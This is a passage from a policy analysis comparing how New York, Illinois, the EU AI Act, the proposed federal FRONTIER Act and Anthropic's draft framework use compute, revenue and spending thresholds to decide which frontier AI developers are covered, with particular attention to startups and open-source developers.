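The office's powers and the developers' duties both begin on January 1. The Act sets no earlier date for registration and no deadline for the office to make rules. Read literally, it requires a company with a model already running in New York to have a statement on file that day, in a form the office had no power to prescribe any earlier. The department could avoid the problem by publishing a draft form beforehand.

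The office may adopt rules "as needed", a broad power that, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, California did not give its own agency. It may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, under a clause that isn't limited to large frontier developers. On a plain reading, the office could require every frontier developer to identify itself, including those that use their models only internally. It would have trouble enforcing such a rule, because the attorney general can seek the Act's main penalties only from large frontier developers. The office cannot change the 10^26 and $500 million figures, which are in the statute, but from 2028 it can use its annual report to recommend that the legislature change them.

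### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York. Like New York's Act, it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines only large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also protects whistleblowers, which New York's amended Act doesn't.

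According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections apply from January 1, 2027, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2028, to adopt a safety framework and begin annual independent audits. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

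No other state requires these audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on the quality of the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

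The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois requires audits to check this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them safety audits, but the statute requires an audit of compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. Frontier developers below the revenue line have neither a framework nor an auditor, so the state will learn nothing about them from the audits.

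Illinois has no academic exemption, but its definition of deployment excludes making a model available to a third party if the main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. An Illinois university could therefore share a frontier model with other laboratories for study without publishing a transparency report, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents. New York's equivalent clause leaves out research.

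The law has no distillation clause either. It encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models, which would include distilled ones.

Illinois is less clear than California or New York about people who modify someone else's model. An earlier draft said that when an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer was not the frontier developer of the modified version, and that the modifier was covered only if it met the definition of a frontier developer itself. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 21, removed both sentences, and the final text does not contain them.

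The remaining text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. Those specifications count both the original training run and later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a startup that downloads an open-weight frontier model and trains it a little further could become a frontier developer, though a court might well find that too harsh and count only the startup's own compute. The original developer has also lost an express assurance that it is not responsible for other people's versions of its model. This matters most to open-weight developers, who cannot control what others do with their models.

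Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws together a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That would make the exemption nearly national too. A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations and earns $400 million a year has only the lighter duties in all three. Illinois cities cannot add to those duties, because SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

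## The EU AI Act: a lower compute line, no revenue test and a limited open-source exemption

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies of any size. A startup with no sales would have the same duties as Google if each released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is a fifth of the compute threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. These duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The rules apply whether or not the provider has its offices in the EU.

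The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the main duties, which depend on the class of model:

| Class of model | How a model gets there | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Usually, more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
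| General-purpose, released as open source | The same, with a free licence, public parameters and no charge | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Systemic-risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Everything in the first row, open source or not; also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware |

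### How the Commission classifies a model

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the range of tasks it performs competently, but sets no compute threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute.

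The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. An unusually capable model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations may still count as general-purpose. Like California's law, these rules do not cover a model that only designs proteins, however much compute its training took.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

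Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, a model falls into the stricter, systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier. The US state laws instead define any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model, with no presumption to contest.

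Some of the Commission's counting rules matter most for models near the line. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Low-precision operations count in full. But the rules allow a 30% margin of error, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25.

### Duties from the start of training

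The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before pre-training starts, so a company that plans a four-month run of 2 × 10^25 operations should send its notice months before the model is finished. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep checking, since later fine-tuning could take the model over it.

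The EU duty to assess and reduce risks also starts with the large pre-training run and lasts as long as the model is in use. In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has almost no duties until it releases a model.

The Commission considers that a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself to outside systems. California and New York do not require developers to report a theft that hurts no one.

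These duties are written for providers that mean to release their models in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company in Paris that trained a model with 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research would probably not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines narrow this gap by treating internal use as a release when the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An AI company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its products might be covered, but the guidelines do not address that case.

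### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model should not count as systemic-risk. The provider bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, data and expected tools.

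The Commission considers a model with dangerous capabilities to be a systemic-risk model even if it has good safeguards, although the safeguards help the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk.

The duties continue after the provider files its arguments and end only when the Commission tells the provider it accepts them. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

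Smaller developers should find this argument easier to make as the frontier advances, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. If a startup trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the leading models take more than ten times as much, it has a good case that its model is not among the most advanced, unless better algorithms or distillation have made it nearly as capable. A startup with little money but an excellent model would lose the argument, which I think is the right result for a rule about risk.

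### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as systemic-risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions these:

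- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business users and end users;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it has access to.

As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII also presumes that a model has a high impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small company with a popular model could therefore attract regulators' attention when a larger company with few customers would not.

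The Commission could use this power on a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, or on a capable distilled model. None of the three US states has given an agency a comparable power.

It is hard for the Commission to find out about these models because their providers don't have to notify it. Most providers must still keep technical documentation, including the compute they used, and hand it over on request. Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption don't have to keep this documentation, so the Commission would have to rely more on what they publish and on its own tests.

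A provider takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model above 10^25 FLOP if the provider failed to report it. The duties then apply from the day the model crossed that threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

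### What small companies get instead of an exemption

Under Recital 109 of the Act, compliance should take account of a provider's size, and small and medium-sized enterprises, including startups, should have simpler ways to comply. The guidelines offer little specifically for these firms. The most useful shortcut, a voluntary code of practice with concrete measures, is open to providers of any size. A company that follows the code can expect the Commission to check mainly that it does so. Other companies must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act and may face more requests for information and access. Following the code is probably cheaper for a small firm without a legal department.

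The Commission also promised particular consideration to companies that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2, 2025. This helps newcomers of any size, including very large companies.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament approved in June. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and of small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category but are still fairly small. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the transport technology partnership ERTICO, lists simpler technical documentation, lighter quality management and capped fines among the benefits for smaller companies.

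Little of this seems to help a startup that trains large models. The quality management rules, for instance, concern high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. The official texts of Articles 51 and 52 show no changes from the Omnibus, so the 10^25 compute threshold still applies and there is still no revenue test.

The Act's lower fines for small firms may not apply to model providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena, lists the cap for small firms under the Act's general penalties, where a small company's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Fines for model providers fall under a separate article, which sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, "whichever is higher", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

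The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million however small the company is. For a startup with €5 million in turnover, that is three times its annual turnover. The Commission can fine less, and it may treat adherence to the code as a mitigating factor. Still, a frontier developer with revenue just below $500 million could owe millions in the EU but faces no fine under California's Act.

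### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts open-source developers from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The reasoning is that outsiders can already learn a good deal about the model from its published parameters and documentation, but usually little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

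Many open-weight models will not qualify for the exemption, because it requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence may require users to credit the authors or to redistribute the model under the same terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The Commission accepts restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

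To keep the exemption, the provider also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts as payment too. The provider can sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model stays free and usable without them. Very small companies (microenterprises, in EU law) can charge one another without losing the exemption.

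Finally, the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The published material must be clear enough for others to run and modify the model.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption on grounds of transparency, but publishing a model's parameters does not show that anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities or reduced its risks. Openness also weakens the Commission's power to recall a model from the market, because a recall would not reach the copies people have downloaded.

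An open-source startup's duties therefore increase sharply at 10^25 operations. At 9 × 10^24, it needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but at 1.1 × 10^25 it has all the duties of a large closed developer unless it successfully contests the presumption.

### Research models and what happens on release

Article 2 of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion has no compute limit and depends on the model's purpose, so both universities and company research teams can use it. New York's exemption, by contrast, is only for institutions in the state.

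Academic models also influenced the 10^23 figure. The Commission had proposed a lower figure for consultation but raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

Researchers' position is less certain once they release a model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge, and the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example. A university that posts a model's parameters for anyone to download might therefore become a provider, though it could argue that the release was not a commercial activity. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

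The choice of licence could greatly affect a developer's duties. For example, a university might publish a language model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations. If it uses a free licence and the release counts as placing the model on the market, it owes only the copyright policy and the summary of training content. If it restricts the model to non-commercial research, it has a stronger claim to the research exclusion. But if that claim fails, it must meet all the duties for a general-purpose model, because a research-only licence does not qualify as open source.

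The Act deals better than New York's law with companies that obtain models from universities. A company that commissions a model from a university and releases it under its own name is the provider. If a university develops a model and supplies it commercially to a company in the EU, the university is normally the provider. A developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. If a company still builds that model into a product for the EU market, the company becomes the provider.

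### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Five invented cases, including two from the discussion of SB 53, show how the rule works:

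| Original model | Compute added | Amount the modifier must exceed | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes, of a systemic-risk model |
| Systemic-risk, compute unknown | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, of a systemic-risk model |
| Not systemic-risk, compute unknown | 2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |

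In the second case, California's law covers the frontier model but treats no one as its frontier developer. The EU rule makes the startup responsible if it releases the model. The last case leaves a similar gap in the EU, because the combined compute of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the original developer stayed below that threshold and the modifier used too little compute to become a provider. The Commission could respond by designating the model.

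If the original model in the third case took 3 × 10^26 operations and its developer disclosed that figure, the modifier could add up to 10^26 operations without becoming a provider. When the figure is unknown, the limit is thirty times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, and open-weight developers can help them by publishing it.

The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would be easier to exceed when modifying a large model, even if the change were no more significant.

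Someone who modifies an ordinary model has to document only the modification and the new training data, but anyone who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has all the duties, including notification. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

Modifications that remove a model's safeguards will usually take far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines, the original provider does not have to foresee how modifications above that threshold will change the risk, which implies that it should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment. For an open-weight developer, this would mean testing, before it publishes the parameters, how easily others can remove the safeguards.

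### Whether the 10^25 line will move

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so the EU does not need to pass a new law.

Recital 111 gives more efficient hardware and better algorithms as reasons to adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations. More efficient hardware is an argument for raising it, because smaller companies can then afford enough compute to cross it, while better algorithms are an argument for lowering it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

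The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler's rental price implied about $7 million. A well-funded startup can afford either amount.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances. Raising it to 10^26 would match the US state laws and relieve many smaller developers of obligations. The Commission could still designate individual models that fell below the new threshold.

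The alternative is to rely less on compute. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has brought together experts to advise on classifying models and has commissioned outside research. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for that programme, examines classifying models by their reach. The study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. As of July 27, 2026, the Article 51 threshold was still 10^25.

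Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for publishing the first list. Unlike New York's list of developers, a complete EU list would include small companies' models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine their providers, but its capacity to do so is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

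The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29 and describes two sets. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

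The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Many of these companies probably had no systemic-risk model, since Epoch AI had counted only 12 developers with models at or above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. The Commission can fine them for not complying with a request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

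## Bills before the US Congress: counting development spending instead of revenue

The main federal bill of 2026 on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would classify developers by their AI spending as well as their revenue. It would also override much of the three state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since circulated a rival draft.

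### Three tiers and two size tests

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations and classifies every developer above it as a frontier developer, whatever its size. A developer enters either of the two higher tiers only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
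|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The totals include affiliates and cover three years, so the large tier's thresholds average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

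Spending counts if it goes to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The total therefore includes salaries, data and failed experiments, which New York's original cost test left out. The developer's accounting methods make no difference. If a startup pays $1.2 billion for chips and uses them only for training, the full amount counts at once, even though its accounts may spread the cost over five years. If the chips are used half the time to answer customers' queries, about half the cost should be excluded, though the bill gives no method for dividing it.

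Under the Act, a developer's status could change on the first day of any month. A startup whose development spending passed $1 billion on June 20 would become a large frontier developer on July 1, provided it also had the required revenue. If the Act had been in force for at least a year, the startup would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. By contrast, California's revenue test can leave a fast-growing company in the lighter tier for a year or more.

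The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which set its size thresholds by revenue alone. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's large tier began at $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year. Even the basic tier had a minimum revenue, which the state laws lack, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The LessWrong post had objected that a rich laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without having any obligations, and its author considers this problem fixed.

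Counting spending only partly closes the gap for developers without revenue. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing would have the basic duties, but the $50 million revenue floor would keep it out of the large tier until it has customers. The spending test would also leave out some companies that California counts as large. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $700 million on AI over three years is a large frontier developer in California but would be in the lowest federal tier.

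Two definitions need fixing. Read literally, "affiliate" covers only control through an intermediary, so the revenue of a parent company that owns its laboratory directly would not count, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. As in Illinois, the wording also leaves it unclear whether a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

### What each tier must do

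The duties are cumulative:

| Tier | Duties added at this tier | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; make no knowingly false statements in it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; register every year; send the government summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | The same, or $10,000 a day for failing to register |
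| Very large | Retain a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

For small developers, the biggest change from state law is in the penalties. California, New York and Illinois fine only large frontier developers, but the federal bill's fine would apply in every tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill focuses only on a handful of companies and not on startups. That description fits the upper tiers, but a startup with no sales could owe a million dollars a day for not publishing a transparency report.

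The incident rule is also stricter than California's or New York's. It covers any theft of a frontier model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them, even if no one is hurt. A startup whose model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would have three days to tell the Department of Commerce.

One gap remains from the state laws. Registration and reports on internal use begin at the large tier, so a frontier developer in the lowest tier that never releases its model may be unknown to the government until something goes wrong. The transparency report does not help much either, because it must list the risk assessments a developer carried out under its safety framework, and a developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework.

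The large tier's auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The top tier's verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for every framework, so a large developer could not pass its audit by writing an undemanding one, which is possible in Illinois.

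### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies to all three tiers. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can take effect without warning if the risk is too imminent to give one. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed with new findings. Violating an order could lead to penalties of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

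Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This is the bill's only provision on distillation. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. An unrelated company that had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

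This power does not cover a developer that has never passed 10^26 operations, however dangerous its model. For developers above that threshold, the Secretary must learn of the danger before acting. In the lowest tier, the Secretary would usually learn of it from the developer's incident report or from a tip, since the bill also lets members of the public report incidents.

### Thresholds that can only rise

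The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Every two years the office would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons.

The criteria fit badly with this one-way power. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Advances in algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved as dangerous as today's frontier models, the office could not extend coverage to its developer, and Congress would have to pass another law. The European Commission, by contrast, can lower its threshold.

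### The case for regulating the developer

A year before the FRONTIER Act, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations. Coverage could depend on a developer's annual spending on AI research or compute rather than on the features of any one model.

They argue, in part, that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and they doubt that a regulator could easily keep revising it. Training compute is also a less complete measure of what a system can do than it used to be, because developers now combine several models with other software, and the combination's abilities depend partly on how much computing power they use to run it.

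Some dangers have little to do with a model's properties. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control, or a rival might steal an unpublished training method. A regulator that looks at the whole company can ask about both. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they think the most important task for now is letting officials and the public learn how large the risks are.

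The proposal to regulate companies would keep rules on models or uses but give them less weight. The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach, because the 10^26 compute threshold still determines which companies are covered. A company that spent $20 billion on systems built entirely from models below that threshold would have no obligations under the act.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objected to generic tests of company size because a small organisation can build a dangerous model. This is also the main objection to a spending test, which does little to solve the problem. If DeepSeek's entire effort had cost $560 million, a hundred times the higher estimate for training DeepSeek-V3, it would still have been below the large tier.

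A startup could spend $900 million in three years and remain in the lowest tier. If it put a third of that into one training run, at about $35 million per 10^26 operations, it could train a model with roughly 8.6 × 10^26 operations. As computing prices fall, the same money will buy a larger training run each year, and the Under Secretary could not lower the spending threshold to compensate.

Spending is also harder to check than revenue. The bill counts only amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably excludes a foreign developer's payments to staff and suppliers in its own country. A Chinese developer that sold its model in the United States might therefore never reach the large tier.

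### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, protect their models from theft and give independent evaluators access.

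The framework covers a company that meets either the spending test or the revenue test, so it would cover a laboratory with no sales that spends $1.5 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act would leave that laboratory in the lowest tier. Counting only revenue from AI also spares universities and retailers. But the spending threshold is three times the FRONTIER Act's, and the framework has no lower tier. A company that spends $900 million a year, earns $400 million from AI and has trained a model with 10^27 operations would have no duties under the framework, but would be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act.

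The framework would have a government agency review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may then make sense.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the text leaked. A spokesperson said that it represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts describes the size tests as part of the framework in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but does not say that the draft repeats them. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said that the draft closely matches the framework. The draft therefore probably keeps the tests, but none of these accounts quotes the clause. The figure of 10^25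 for the draft's compute threshold comes from the draft's best-known critic.

### Would a 10^25 line reach most startups?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticised the draft in a post on X, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced in October. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb, which would favour the established laboratories. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a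 hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right about compute. If prices keep halving every two years, 10^25 operations will cost less than $1 million in 2030, which many startups could afford. A law that used only this threshold would eventually cover companies far from the frontier.

Under the framework, a startup that trains ten such models, earns $20 million a year and spends $100 million is exempt because it falls short of both size tests, $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Cheaper computing would not change that. The lower compute threshold affects only companies that pass a size test and whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Sacks's claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is correct only if the draft dropped the size tests, which the published accounts leave open.

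A narrower version of his point is still correct. The framework does not define AI-derived revenue, so if a software company adds AI features to an existing product, regulators could count all of that product's sales. The yearly review could also tighten the criteria.

His argument applies better to the FRONTIER Act. Its lowest tier has no size test, so as computing gets cheaper, many startups could have to produce transparency reports and face fines. The Under Secretary could prevent this by raising the compute threshold, which is the best argument for giving the Under Secretary that power.

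Anthropic does not seem to have answered Sacks on the figure itself. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics of the draft in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. The four main criticisms he listed concerned preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power and the lessons of the summer's incidents, not the compute line. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had responded a year earlier to Sacks's general charge that the company was using regulation to harm startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported Clark's view that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit the whole ecosystem.

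### What safety advocates object to

Advocates of stricter rules also attacked the draft. Most of the reactions that thezvi collected concern enforcement and state law, but some bear on which developers the draft would cover.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but said its rulemaking powers were almost nonexistent compared with the FRONTIER Act's. If he is right, Commerce might be unable to raise or lower the thresholds, although the framework had called for a yearly review. Ramakrishnan, whose paper had argued for regulating large developers, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

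Bores said that the draft was weaker than existing state laws in places, including on internal use and the types of risk covered. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objected that it appeared to let only the federal government, not states, suspend a dangerous model. If that federal power applied only to developers above the size tests, neither the states nor the federal government could use these laws to stop a smaller developer with a dangerous model. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language on state law, and that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut a model down.

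### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. A state could argue that an existing law is not "new", but the summary suggests that existing laws are covered too.

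The ban would override most of the three laws' requirements, including Illinois's audits. Whistleblower protections would probably remain in force because they fall outside the three areas. The ban would probably bar the independent testing in the proposals that California published in November, but it might not bar the proposed requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and set rules for businesses that only use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

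The preemption clause applies more broadly than the bill's duties. Those duties start at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state incident reporting covers any AI model and any company that builds one. A state could not require a report from a startup whose distilled model took 10^25 operations, even though the startup would have no duties to Commerce under the bill. A state would have a better argument for requiring disclosure and audits, because those parts of the clause concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models.

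The bill could also leave a gap in the first year after enactment, when a large developer might have no enforceable duty anywhere in the United States to keep a safety framework. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so the ban would apply from enactment, but federal safety frameworks and compliance audits would not be due for a year. The top tier's verification could start later still.

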